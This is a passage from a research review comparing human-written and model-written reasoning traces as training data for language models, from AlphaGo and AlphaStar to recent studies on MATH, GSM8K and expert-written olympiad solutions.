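$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where π_a is the search's probability for move a, p_a is the network's, z is the eventual result and v the network's prediction of it. The last term discourages overfitting. The middle term is essentially the fine-tuning loss from the first section, with the search in the role of the human author. A better network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to imitate. Low-temperature sampling only removed the slips of human chess players, whereas this loop could find moves that nobody had played.

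Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games, with all the probability in π on the move the person had chosen. This network played better than the self-taught player at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. As the theory section explained, imitation training treats a move that is better than the teacher's as a poor imitation.

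AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo is weaker evidence than it seems that human games held AlphaGo back, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design and training method. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same design and algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not keep it at a human level. AlphaGo Zero, after a longer run with a larger network, beat Master 89–11. But Master also relied on some hand-built features, so even this margin isn't due to the human games alone.

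*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a successor that extended the approach to chess and shogi.

### StarCraft, where people were hard to do without

Human data was essential in the video game StarCraft II. Players build an economy and an army, see only part of the map, and issue thousands of commands in a game of about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a system that first learned to imitate players in the top 22% from 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. After reinforcement learning against a large pool of its own versions, it was above 99.8%.

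Vinyals and colleagues then varied how much AlphaStar used the human data, in a simplified setting with one map and one pairing of armies. The ratings start at 0 for a program that never acts.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human-like play | 1400 |
| The same, with rewards for following sampled human strategies | 1540 |

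Without human games, AlphaStar played worse than the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which had a rating of 418. Training it to imitate human games and then continuing without them raised its rating only 84 points above imitation alone. Most of the later gain came from continuing to use the human games throughout training, which preserved a variety of strategies that the program would otherwise have dropped.

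Vinyals and colleagues' explanation is that good strategies are hard to find by accident. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Getting any benefit takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, with about 10²⁶ options at each. In Go, by contrast, even random play ends in a scored result, and the program knows the rules exactly, so it can search ahead for better moves.

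Suppose a strategy requires 20 correct choices in a row. A learner that gets each one right 10% of the time will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If mediocre demonstrations raise that rate to 70%, it will succeed about once in 1,250 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. The demonstrator only has to be good enough to make a first success likely. Experiments that guide language models with part of an expert solution rely on the same effect.

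AlphaGo Zero searched ahead and AlphaStar did not, so the two programs differ in more than the difficulty of exploration. The StarCraft comparison also used a fixed amount of training, so it doesn't rule out a program learning the game alone.

### Experts that give no reasons

A poker solver plays almost perfectly but, unlike a human novice, gives no explanation. In *LeAct* (July 2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues tried to use such experts to teach written reasoning by having the student model supply the reasons.

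The student was Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. For each position, the researchers gave it a rough description of the solver's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and had it write eight explanations of why that was right. They scored each explanation z by how much it helped the student predict the expert's action y in position x:

$$\Delta(z) = \log p_\theta(y\mid x,z) - \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

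The second term comes from reasoning the student writes without seeing the expert's choice. If an explanation raises the probability of the right action from 0.2 to 0.6, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1. LeAct keeps up to two explanations with a positive Δ per position. It fine-tunes the student to write them from the position alone and then give the solver's strategy. The improved student writes new explanations for the next round.

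Yang and colleagues measured most results by exploitability, the amount an ideal opponent could win against a strategy (0 is perfect). They compared LeAct with plain imitation of the solver's actions and with expert iteration. In expert iteration, the student reasons without seeing the answer and trains on the attempts that come closest to the solver's strategy.

| Version of Leduc poker | Plain imitation | Expert iteration | LeAct |
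|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 situations | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| About 47,000 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| About 80,000 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |

Reasons didn't help on the two smaller games, where the student could more or less memorise the solver's answers. They helped on the largest game and on card ranks absent from training. On those unseen ranks, LeAct scored 0.72 and the other two methods scored more than 2 (lower is better). LeAct's score was still about 20 times worse than its score on familiar cards in the same game, so it carried over only part of what it had learned.

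On a simulated block-stacking task, LeAct placed 35% of the blocks correctly with one attempt, compared with 54% for the model it started from. In the best of 64 attempts, LeAct placed 89% correctly and the starting model 82%. Rankings can reverse in this way between pass@1 and pass@k.

LeAct depends more on other language models than its premise implies. The student couldn't write useful explanations at first, so Yang and colleagues started it on examples from a frontier model. In block stacking, the "expert" was a set of successful attempts by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Yang and colleagues also tested only one student, and it is unclear whether a much stronger one would gain anything.

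A high Δ also doesn't make an explanation true. The solver computed its strategy numerically and had no verbal reasons to recover, so the text is at best a rationale that happens to help the student, and it may only repeat the solver's strategy. In a variant that trained the student on its own stated strategy instead of the solver's, 93.6% of the explanations did so. In the main version, explanations that didn't quote the solver's numbers scored better on average than those that did, which is some evidence against copying.

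### From moves to sentences

A program can estimate how good a move is by playing on from it many times and counting wins. Similarly, a line in the solution to a mathematics problem with a known answer can be scored by having a model finish the solution from that line many times and counting how often it is right. But the result depends on which model finishes the solution. In the exercise from the first section, the line "the remainder is always 14" would help a weak model a great deal, while a strong one would have found it anyway. A false sentence may not lower the success rate if the model ignores it. LeAct's score has the same limitation, since it measures how useful an explanation is to one particular student.

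Where there is no answer to check, people can still rank whole pieces of reasoning, as the online workers ranked video game demonstrations. T-REX suggests that a learner trained on such rankings can outperform its demonstrators, if the rankings are reasonably accurate and the learner doesn't find a loophole in the reward. D-REX's use of noise probably carries over less well to reasoning, because a single random change can make a proof wrong, while a few random moves make a game only somewhat worse.

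The gap between predicting people and performing well should carry over directly to written reasoning. A lower loss on expert solutions shows that a model predicts experts better, but only a separate test can show whether it solves more problems.

AlphaGo Zero's start without human games has no real counterpart in language models, because a base model has already been trained on a huge amount of human writing. Training a base model by reinforcement learning without demonstrations is closer to how AlphaGo Master began. Experiments on language models can test whether further human examples help, and whether examples written by another model would do as well.

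## Controlled comparisons: human-written and model-written solutions to the same problems

A direct way to find out what human solutions add is to train two copies of a model on the same problems, one on solutions by people and the other on solutions by a model. Most of the experiments use public collections that come with human solutions: GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition problems for school students) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks). The copy trained on model-written solutions has usually performed better. Nearly all of the trained models were small and solved far fewer of the problems than the people who wrote the solutions, so the difference didn't arise because the models had surpassed those people.

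### The first comparisons

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) trained Google's PaLM 2 models on solutions the models had written. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a model wrote 32 solutions, and a program kept up to ten that ended in the right answer. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on these, had the improved model write new solutions, and repeated the process. They did the same for programming, with 64 attempts per problem, and used test cases to check the solutions. Accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points in both subjects, well above what the same models reached with human solutions. Three rounds brought the largest model to 41.9% on MATH, while a single round with three times as many attempts gave 40.3%. In programming, the second round made the results worse, probably because the model overfit a small set of problems.

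Singh and colleagues point out that this comparison favored the model's solutions, because people had written only one per problem. They therefore took the roughly 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once, and compared training on one human-written solution to each with training on one model-written solution. Training on the model's solutions still worked better. A smaller PaLM 2 model also learned more from the larger one's solutions than from people's. The researchers guessed that model-written text is closer to what the model being trained would have written. Their fairer test is still biased against people's solutions, because it leaves out the third of the problems that the model never solved.

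In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned two small chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, on up to 1,000 problems per subject, with either human solutions or answers by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mistral scored 41% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, 43% after training on human solutions and 60% after training on GPT-4's. On algebra problems from MATH, the scores were 19%, 21% and 30%. Llama gained much less, reaching 15% on algebra with GPT-4's answers and 13% with human solutions.

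Training on human algebra solutions also made Mistral worse at arithmetic, lowering its GSM8K score from 41% to 26%. Training on GPT-4's solutions to the same algebra problems raised it to 55%. Correct algebra seems unlikely to make a model worse at arithmetic, so the cause was probably the way people had written the solutions.

GPT-4's algebra solutions were about twice as long as the human ones, and most researchers at the time credited the extra detail for their advantage as training data. But when Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on even more detailed GPT-4 solutions, its algebra score fell from 30% to 24%. They also had Mistral attempt each problem and asked GPT-4 to correct the mistakes with as few changes as possible. The corrected attempts were shorter than GPT-4's own answers, and training on them worked about as well, giving Mistral a score of 31% on algebra.

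Human-written explanations are sometimes better training data than a model's own. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, Mistral scored 68% after training on human explanations and 59% after training on its own correct answers. The researchers read those answers and found that Mistral had often picked the right option for bad reasons.

### Right answers, wrong answers and human solutions

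Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, ran a broader comparison and added solutions with wrong answers. They trained base models from three families, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. A larger model, Gemma-2-27B, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers randomly picked one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, where available. For MATH, this gave 5,809 right solutions and 6,076 wrong ones, compared with 7,500 human-written solutions. They cut every set to 594 examples for GSM8K and 354 for MBPP. In some runs, they also used human solutions that a model had reworded.

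| Student and test | Human solutions | Model solutions, right answer | Model solutions, wrong answer | Human solutions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 23% | 19% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30% | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 58% | 59% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22% | 29% | 26% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40% | 49% | 43% | 45% |
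| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28% | 47% | 45% | 46% |

Students trained on human solutions scored lowest in every row, even below those trained on model solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. Each score is the student's best at any point in training, so every column is slightly inflated. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, Chandra and colleagues repeated the training five times, and the averages were 16.2% for human solutions, 22.3% for correct model solutions and 18.3% for wrong ones. The 95% confidence intervals were all within a percentage point either way, so chance doesn't explain the differences in that row.

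Fine-tuning on hundreds or thousands of human solutions did not raise either model's score above what it reached without fine-tuning. With just four worked examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH and Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% on GSM8K. The human solutions seem to have taught these models little that they couldn't already do with a few examples.

One student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was an exception. It solved 53% of the MATH problems before training and 56% after training on human solutions, and none of the model-written sets raised its score above 56%. Chandra and colleagues think it had already learned about as much as it could from problems of this kind. Its large gain on MBPP, where it still had room to improve, fits with this explanation.

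### The distribution gap in numbers

The researchers measured the distribution gap by the fine-tuning loss at the very start of training, averaged over tokens. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, it was 0.86 for human text, 0.57 for right model solutions and 0.58 for wrong ones. The loss is a negative logarithm, so these numbers convert directly into probabilities:

$$e^{-0.86}\approx 0.42 \qquad\qquad e^{-0.57}\approx 0.57$$

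The student gave tokens of human text a probability of 0.42 and tokens of model text 0.57 (both geometric means). The difference compounds with every token. At these rates, a 100-token human solution is about four trillion times less likely under the student than a model solution of the same length.

Texts with a starting loss near 0.57 don't all teach equally well, so closeness to the student isn't all that matters. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write deliberately terrible solutions, full of invented formulas, and mixed them with its correct ones in different proportions. The starting loss stayed between 0.55 and 0.59. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy dropped from 23% with no terrible solutions to 18% when they made up a quarter of the set, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all the solutions were terrible. The untrained model had scored 12% without examples. So distribution can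 matter more than correctness, as the paper's subtitle claims, when errors are mild, but not when they are severe.

Of ten ordinary wrong-answer solutions that the researchers read closely, six had only minor problems, while four of ten right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. A right-answer solution counted the programs with both mathematics courses three times and got 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which happens to be correct. A wrong-answer solution split the cases properly but used six instead of three for the number of ways to choose two courses from three, and got 15. The second solution is surely better to learn from, but a program that checks final answers would discard it and keep the first.

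Right answers mattered more in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B reached 36% when trained on right solutions and 16% when trained on wrong ones. There were no human solutions for this task. A right answer in Countdown is harder to reach by luck, because the answer is the whole expression.

### Rewording the human solutions

The human sets differed from the model sets in both content and wording. To separate the two, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B rewrite the human MATH solutions in its own style, keeping the steps and answer the same. Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 30% with the originals to 37% with the reworded versions, its best result with any training set. Gemma-2-2B's score rose from 17% to 20%, about halfway to its score with model solutions. Rewording the human programs for MBPP also helped all three student models.

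The human-written mathematics was therefore useful to these students once it was reworded. Gemma-2-9B even did better with human arguments reworded by a model than with the model's own arguments, but the gap was only 3 percentage points, or 15 of the 500 test problems, and could be luck.

Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, then sorted the versions by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is higher for less familiar text. On algebra, Mistral scored 30% after training on the more familiar wording and 23% after training on the less familiar one. They also had Mistral restyle the human GSM8K solutions, with no stronger model involved, and its score rose from 43% to 51%, although a quarter of the rewrites were wrong and had to be dropped. *Mind the Gap* (2025) and *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) likewise report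 better results when the training text is closer to what the student would write.

Average probability can't fully explain these results, because rewording the human solutions barely changed the measured gap. In *Shape of Thought*, their perplexity fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, which raises a typical token's probability from 25.0% to 25.8%. (These perplexities must come from a different calculation than the starting losses, since a loss of 0.86 would give a perplexity of about 2.4.) The drop in loss is about 0.03 per token, roughly a tenth of the difference between human and model text. Yet with the reworded solutions, one student got half of the gain it got from model solutions, and the other got more than the full gain.

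Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with style. In the only mathematical example printed in the paper, the reworded solution spells out the formula for the area of a circle, which the human author took for granted. It also ends with a "Final Answer" line in the format the test requires, which the human version lacks. If the whole set follows this pattern, the student models were partly learning how to present a final answer.

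A few very surprising tokens may also cause most of the harm, and rewording may remove some of them without changing the average much. For example, if a rewrite of the polished solution from the first section began by announcing a division by n + 3, the opening identity would be easier to predict.

*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares paired solutions to 4,895 hard problems and finds that people and models systematically use different strategies to reach correct answers. Rewording the human solutions in *Shape of Thought* helped even though it kept their strategy, so strategy probably wasn't the main obstacle for the students and problems in that study.

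The human solutions were short and polished, written for readers who could fill in the gaps, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of human authorship from the effect of writing in that style. They therefore don't show that human authorship itself is a handicap. People can write differently when asked, as experts did in a later study of 50 problems.

### Text can be too familiar

If familiarity were the explanation, a student model should learn best from its own solutions. Gemma-2-2B scored 19% on MATH after training on its own correct solutions and 23% after training on those of Gemma-2-27B. But the small model had solved only 1,295 of the training problems, presumably the easy ones, so this isn't a clean test. Llama-3.1-8B had solved 3,497 and did about equally well with either source.

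*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a larger scale. Eleven reasoning models each wrote traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained five base models on each set. They then checked how well measurements taken before training predicted the trained models' scores. Average loss per token predicted the scores only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect ranking).

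The results for one student, Qwen2.5-7B, suggest why. A student seems to learn little from text it would have written anyway, and to have trouble learning from text too unlike its own. Qwen2.5-7B reached 47.6% with the most familiar traces, which had a loss of 0.55. It reached 52.0% with slightly less familiar ones, at 0.65, but only 42.7% with very unfamiliar ones, at 1.36.

Yang and colleagues propose a measure that takes account of both problems:

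$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\mathrm{rank}_k,\,100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

Here p_k is the probability that the student gives to the k-th token of the trace, and rank_k is that token's place when all possible tokens are ordered from most to least likely. A lower ratio is better. A token with probability 0.01 might rank third, for a ratio of about 0.7, or fiftieth, for a ratio of about 11. The third-ranked token is new to the student in the sense that it is unlikely, but it is still near the top of the student's ranking. The ratio had a correlation of 0.86 with the students' scores. When the researchers used it to pick one of 33 traces for each problem, Qwen3-14B reached 78.6%, compared with 73.4% when they picked the most probable trace and 70.2% when they picked at random.

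All of these traces came from models, so it is still a guess that the same ratio would separate good human solutions from bad ones. This would be easy to check. If the ratio works, an expert could use it to decide which lines to expand before anyone trains a model on them.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found a case in which the reasoning traces that were easier to learn produced clearly worse models. They trained four base models on traces by DeepSeek-R1 and by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the same half a million problems, all with correct answers. The training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek-R1 traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss-120b traces. Yet all four models did better on average when trained on the gpt-oss-120b traces, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.5% with them against 29.5% with DeepSeek-R1's. The researchers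 attribute the gap to DeepSeek-R1's tendency to start new approaches without following them through, which the trained models picked up. Removing the traces that branched most often raised scores by an average of 3.6 percentage points. This is direct evidence that models learn the form of the reasoning they are trained on, and that this can make them less accurate.

Yang and colleagues got the opposite result from the same two teachers. Their Llama-3.1-8B scored 28% when trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 15% when trained on gpt-oss-120b's. The studies used different tests, but their most striking difference is the amount of training data, 5,000 problems in one study and about 500,000 in the other. A student model may need many examples to learn an unfamiliar style, after which the quality of the reasoning matters more. If so, human solutions are at their greatest disadvantage in small datasets,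 which are what experts usually produce because their time is expensive.

### A model's own traces against a stronger model's

The students so far were mostly base models or early chat models. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the reasoning of models that had already learned to reason at length. They had the student write traces for 1,000 hard problems, then cut each trace to the shortest opening that let a related model without long reasoning find the answer. If that model needed no help, they removed the reasoning, and if no opening was enough, they kept the full trace. They then trained the student on the result.

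To see whether the author mattered, they repeated this with traces by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

| Training text | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| The student's own traces | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 43.3% | 26.7% |

The student learned more from its own traces on both of these mathematics competitions, but each has only 30 problems, so the difference is two problems on AIME and eight on HMMT. The scores are also unstable. The table shows a large improvement on HMMT after the student trained on its own traces. But in the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the original Qwen3-4B-Thinking, apparently the same student, scored 39.4% on HMMT, and the version trained on its own traces scored 32.7%.

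Those averaged results are a better guide. Over five mathematics tests, the original Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 59.3%. Training on its own shortened traces lowered this to 56.4%, and training on an existing set of 1,000 outside traces lowered it to 51.4%, so its own text did less harm. The model was already good enough that training on 1,000 fixed examples of either kind mostly disrupted what it could do.

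Fan and colleagues found the reverse in three other students, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Training on the outside traces raised the largest student's average from 51.6% to 57.2%, while training on its own shortened traces lowered it to 50.9%. The two smaller students showed the same pattern. Some of the difference is due to shortening, since the outside traces were about as long as what these students normally wrote. But the outside traces also seem to have come from DeepSeek-R1, and if so, the students were already familiar with that style of reasoning. Traces from a stronger author can still help a reasoning model, at least when the model has already learned to write like that author.

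## Asking experts to write out their full thinking

Asking experts to leave in their wrong turns and checks is one way to test whether human solutions made poor training data because they were polished. A team led by NVIDIA researchers tried this without success. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* that a model trained on the experts' written thinking solved about a quarter as many test problems as the same model trained on a reasoning model's traces.

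### Fifty problems, four versions

The volunteers were former contest mathematicians, now students, professors and engineers. Du and colleagues gave them 50 problems picked at random from the Art of Problem Solving forums, mostly at the level of the qualifying contests for the US olympiad. One was to find all integer solutions of x² + 2y² = z².

For the first version, the volunteers wrote out their thinking in as much detail as they could. Du and colleagues told them not to copy the style of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The solutions often explained more than a textbook would.

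The second version divided each solution into phases with headings such as "Let's consider a straightforward approach", "But wait..." when an obstacle came up, and "Let's try another approach". The third added a section on special cases near the start. The section came from a classroom technique the team calls "going back to the first grade", in which students first try a much simpler form of the problem.

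The fourth version rearranged the steps of the human solutions into the order in which someone might have discovered them. The team had noticed that people tend to state a conclusion before the steps that support it, while a reasoning model's output shows results as they emerge. The output might show that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are, and only then that the triangle is equilateral.

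Du and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on each version. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the base model on 50 traces that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the same developer, wrote for the same problems. The test had 256 contest problems from 2024 and 2025, each with a single numerical answer. Every model made 64 attempts at each problem, and they scored both the average attempt and the most common answer. They counted a model as having learned to reason if it clearly beat Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger mathematics model that doesn't write long traces.

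| Training text | Average length in tokens | Average attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model's traces | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Human, version 1 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by a model | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Version 4, edited by a model that also saw example traces | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
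| None (larger comparison model) | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |

Just 20 of the reasoning model's traces were enough to reach 17.1%. Revising the human text didn't help, though the decline from version 1 to version 4 probably means little, since it was fewer than three problems out of 256.

The base model scored 5.4% with 20 of the reasoning model's traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning. Training on the human text therefore produced about the same score as prompting alone. Training on polished solutions had a similar result in *Shape of Thought*.

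The human text compares better in the last column. The model trained on version 1 got the right answer in only 5.5% of attempts, but its most common answer was right for 15.2% of problems, close to the larger model's 16.1%. So this model could reach the right answer on a fair number of problems, but very unreliably, and its wrong answers varied enough that taking the most common answer removed many of them.

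### Why the experts' text taught so little

Du and colleagues suggest that people reconstruct their reasoning instead of recording it, because they write a solution after they have solved the problem. They also point out that several people wrote the solutions, each in their own style, while a model's traces are much more uniform. With only 50 examples, the student model had little chance to learn what the solutions had in common.

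Version 4 was meant to fix the reconstruction, but the score hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against the first explanation, because the team was rearranging finished solutions. A plausible order of discovery is still a reconstruction, and a "But wait..." is staged if the writer already knows what is wrong. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes using staged mistakes to make a model's traces less useful to anyone trying to copy it by training on them. In one of the paper's four styles, the model commits to a wrong method, states a wrong number, retracts it and starts again.

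A model's edits more than doubled the score of version 4, to 10.0%, and cut the text by more than half. Du and colleagues attribute the gain to more consistent structure. But the editor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was closely related to the student model, so the gain may instead have come from wording closer to the student's own. The traces from QwQ-32B-Preview had the same advantage.

The study is also limited to 50 problems and one base model. The student trained on the same 50 texts 50 times, which is a hard way to learn an unfamiliar style. Two smaller models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, failed to learn even from the reasoning model's traces, so the result depends a lot on the student. The researchers could also choose among 512 traces for each problem, while the experts wrote one solution.

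These results can't be explained by the student being better than its teachers, because the volunteers had competed at this level and the model they were teaching solved about one problem in twenty. Du and colleagues still think that carefully edited human reasoning could work, and they have published all four versions for others to try.

### Recording people while they solve problems

Recording experts as they talk through their work could avoid the need to reconstruct their thinking afterward. Psychologists call this thinking aloud, and it fell out of favor largely because someone had to transcribe and code every recording by hand. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both steps. They recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine numbers to make 24, and turned each transcript into a map of the options the player had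 tried. The software's results agreed moderately well with those of human coders.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta et al., 2025) compared 1,346 such recordings with 450 traces from 15 models on the same 30 problems. The speakers were members of the public, and the problems needed no special knowledge. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 2 on 28 elements of reasoning, and the researchers adjusted for length. On average, the models scored higher than people on checking individual steps (0.67 versus 0.41) and on backtracking (0.30 versus 0.22). People talked more than the models did about their own limits and circumstances.

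These numbers partly reflect what people leave out. Li and colleagues note that speakers don't mention steps they have practised a lot. An expert's recording would then omit the steps the expert found easy, which might be the ones a weaker student needs.

Speech did have one clear advantage over the models' traces. Logical coherence averaged 1.81 in recordings that led to a good answer and 1.02 in the others, so a listener could often tell when the speaker was lost. The gap was only 0.18 for the models. It would be useful to know whether training a model on recordings would make its mistakes easier to spot, even if it solved no more problems.

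Two papers use recordings for other purposes. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) finds that software builds better predictive models of people's decisions when it has their spoken thoughts as well as their choices, so the speech does carry information about how people decide. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares chemistry students' speech with a model's continuations of it, and its subtitle describes the model as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". A model asked to write like a person thinking is therefore a poor substitute for a recording.

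None of these studies trained a reasoning model on what people said, and none recorded experts working on hard mathematics. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) had already argued that datasets leave out how professional mathematicians work. The best test of Du and colleagues' explanation would be to train a model on live recordings of their volunteers, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

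### Wrong answers, random digits and shuffled steps

Researchers can more easily find out what makes a reasoning model's traces work, because they can damage the traces in controlled ways. Du and colleagues tried several variations, each with 50 examples. Training on traces with wrong final answers gave a score of 21.2%, slightly better than the 19.3% from correct ones. Removing the ten most common phrases such as "but wait" left the score at 18.7%. Easy problems worked about as well as hard ones, and five traces for each of ten problems worked as well as one trace for each of 50. Longer traces helped a little. The headings in version 2 of the human solutions had therefore added signal phrases that the student model didn't need.

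Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this more systematically in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the chat version of the same base model, on 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, and then on damaged copies. In the structural tests, they altered only the thinking, not the written solution that followed it.

| Training traces | Average over four mathematics tests |
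|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| "Wait", "but" and similar keywords removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All thinking deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

(The paper prints 56.7% for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

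Li and colleagues conclude that models learn from the structure of a reasoning trace and that the content of individual steps hardly matters. The model trained on shuffled steps learned the phrases people use when reflecting, but not what they are for. More than 92% of its answers began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

The test with random digits, which seems to be the strongest evidence that content is unimportant, may show only that a student can learn despite random errors. If 70% of digits are replaced with a random one, the right digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each wrong digit with probability 0.07, so the right digit is still by far the most common. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, there is nothing left to learn, and the score collapses. The chess players' blunders follow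 the same pattern. Neither result suggests that a student would be unharmed by a plausible wrong method repeated in every trace.

The harm from wrong answers is also hard to measure here, because most of the 3.2-point loss comes from three problems on one 30-problem contest. The harm from shuffling is more certain, because it also shows up on the two larger tests.

Training the model on only the final solutions, with the thinking deleted, made it worse than not training it. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained it on short solutions from a public collection, and its scores fell on all four tests, from 84.8% to 70.4% on the easiest. Polished human solutions have also given poor results, but a model wrote the text used here, so format must be part of the problem, whoever writes the solutions.

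### Imitating the style

If structure is what matters, a model that can't reason at length might still write useful traces by following a template. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested this with about 18,000 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and the same number by GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. They told GPT-4o to frame the problem, explore, verify and combine its findings, and to mark each change of direction with a phrase such as "Wait" or "What if". They kept only traces with correct answers, and made another set by altering GPT-4o's traces to end in a wrong answer.

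| Student and test | Before training | DeepSeek-R1's traces | GPT-4o's imitation | Imitation, wrong answers | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 36.4% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 48.2% | 40.6% |
| Ministral 8B, MATH | 52.8% | 78.2% | 77.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MATH | 76.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

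Training on the imitation traces worked nearly as well as training on the real ones. Wrong answers reduced performance much more here than in the other two studies, but training on traces with wrong answers was still better than no training. Lippmann and Yang avoid claiming that style alone improves reasoning, because the reasoning in the altered traces is still correct until close to the end.

The last row is the most surprising. With the same template in its prompt, GPT-4o solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems, and so did the Qwen student before training. After training on GPT-4o's traces, the student solved 14. It can't have learned to solve the extra problems by copying a teacher that solved only 5.

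Du and colleagues tried something similar and found the opposite. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write exploratory solutions, then edit them to add checks and reflection. Training on 4,953 of these gave at most 12.4%, about the same as the larger comparison model. They judged the added reflection superficial. GPT-4o may have been better at following the template, and its traces covered several subjects and thousands of problems instead of 50. The trained models and the tests also differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

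### Habits that prepare a model for reinforcement learning

A demonstration may be useful even if it doesn't raise accuracy by itself. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, first trained two small base models by reinforcement learning on Countdown, the number game mentioned earlier. A typical task is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did poorly at first, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B stopped improving at about 30%.

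Qwen already tended to check its results and drop approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. Gandhi and colleagues also looked for two other habits, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces with chosen combinations of these habits, fine-tuned Llama on the traces, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen.

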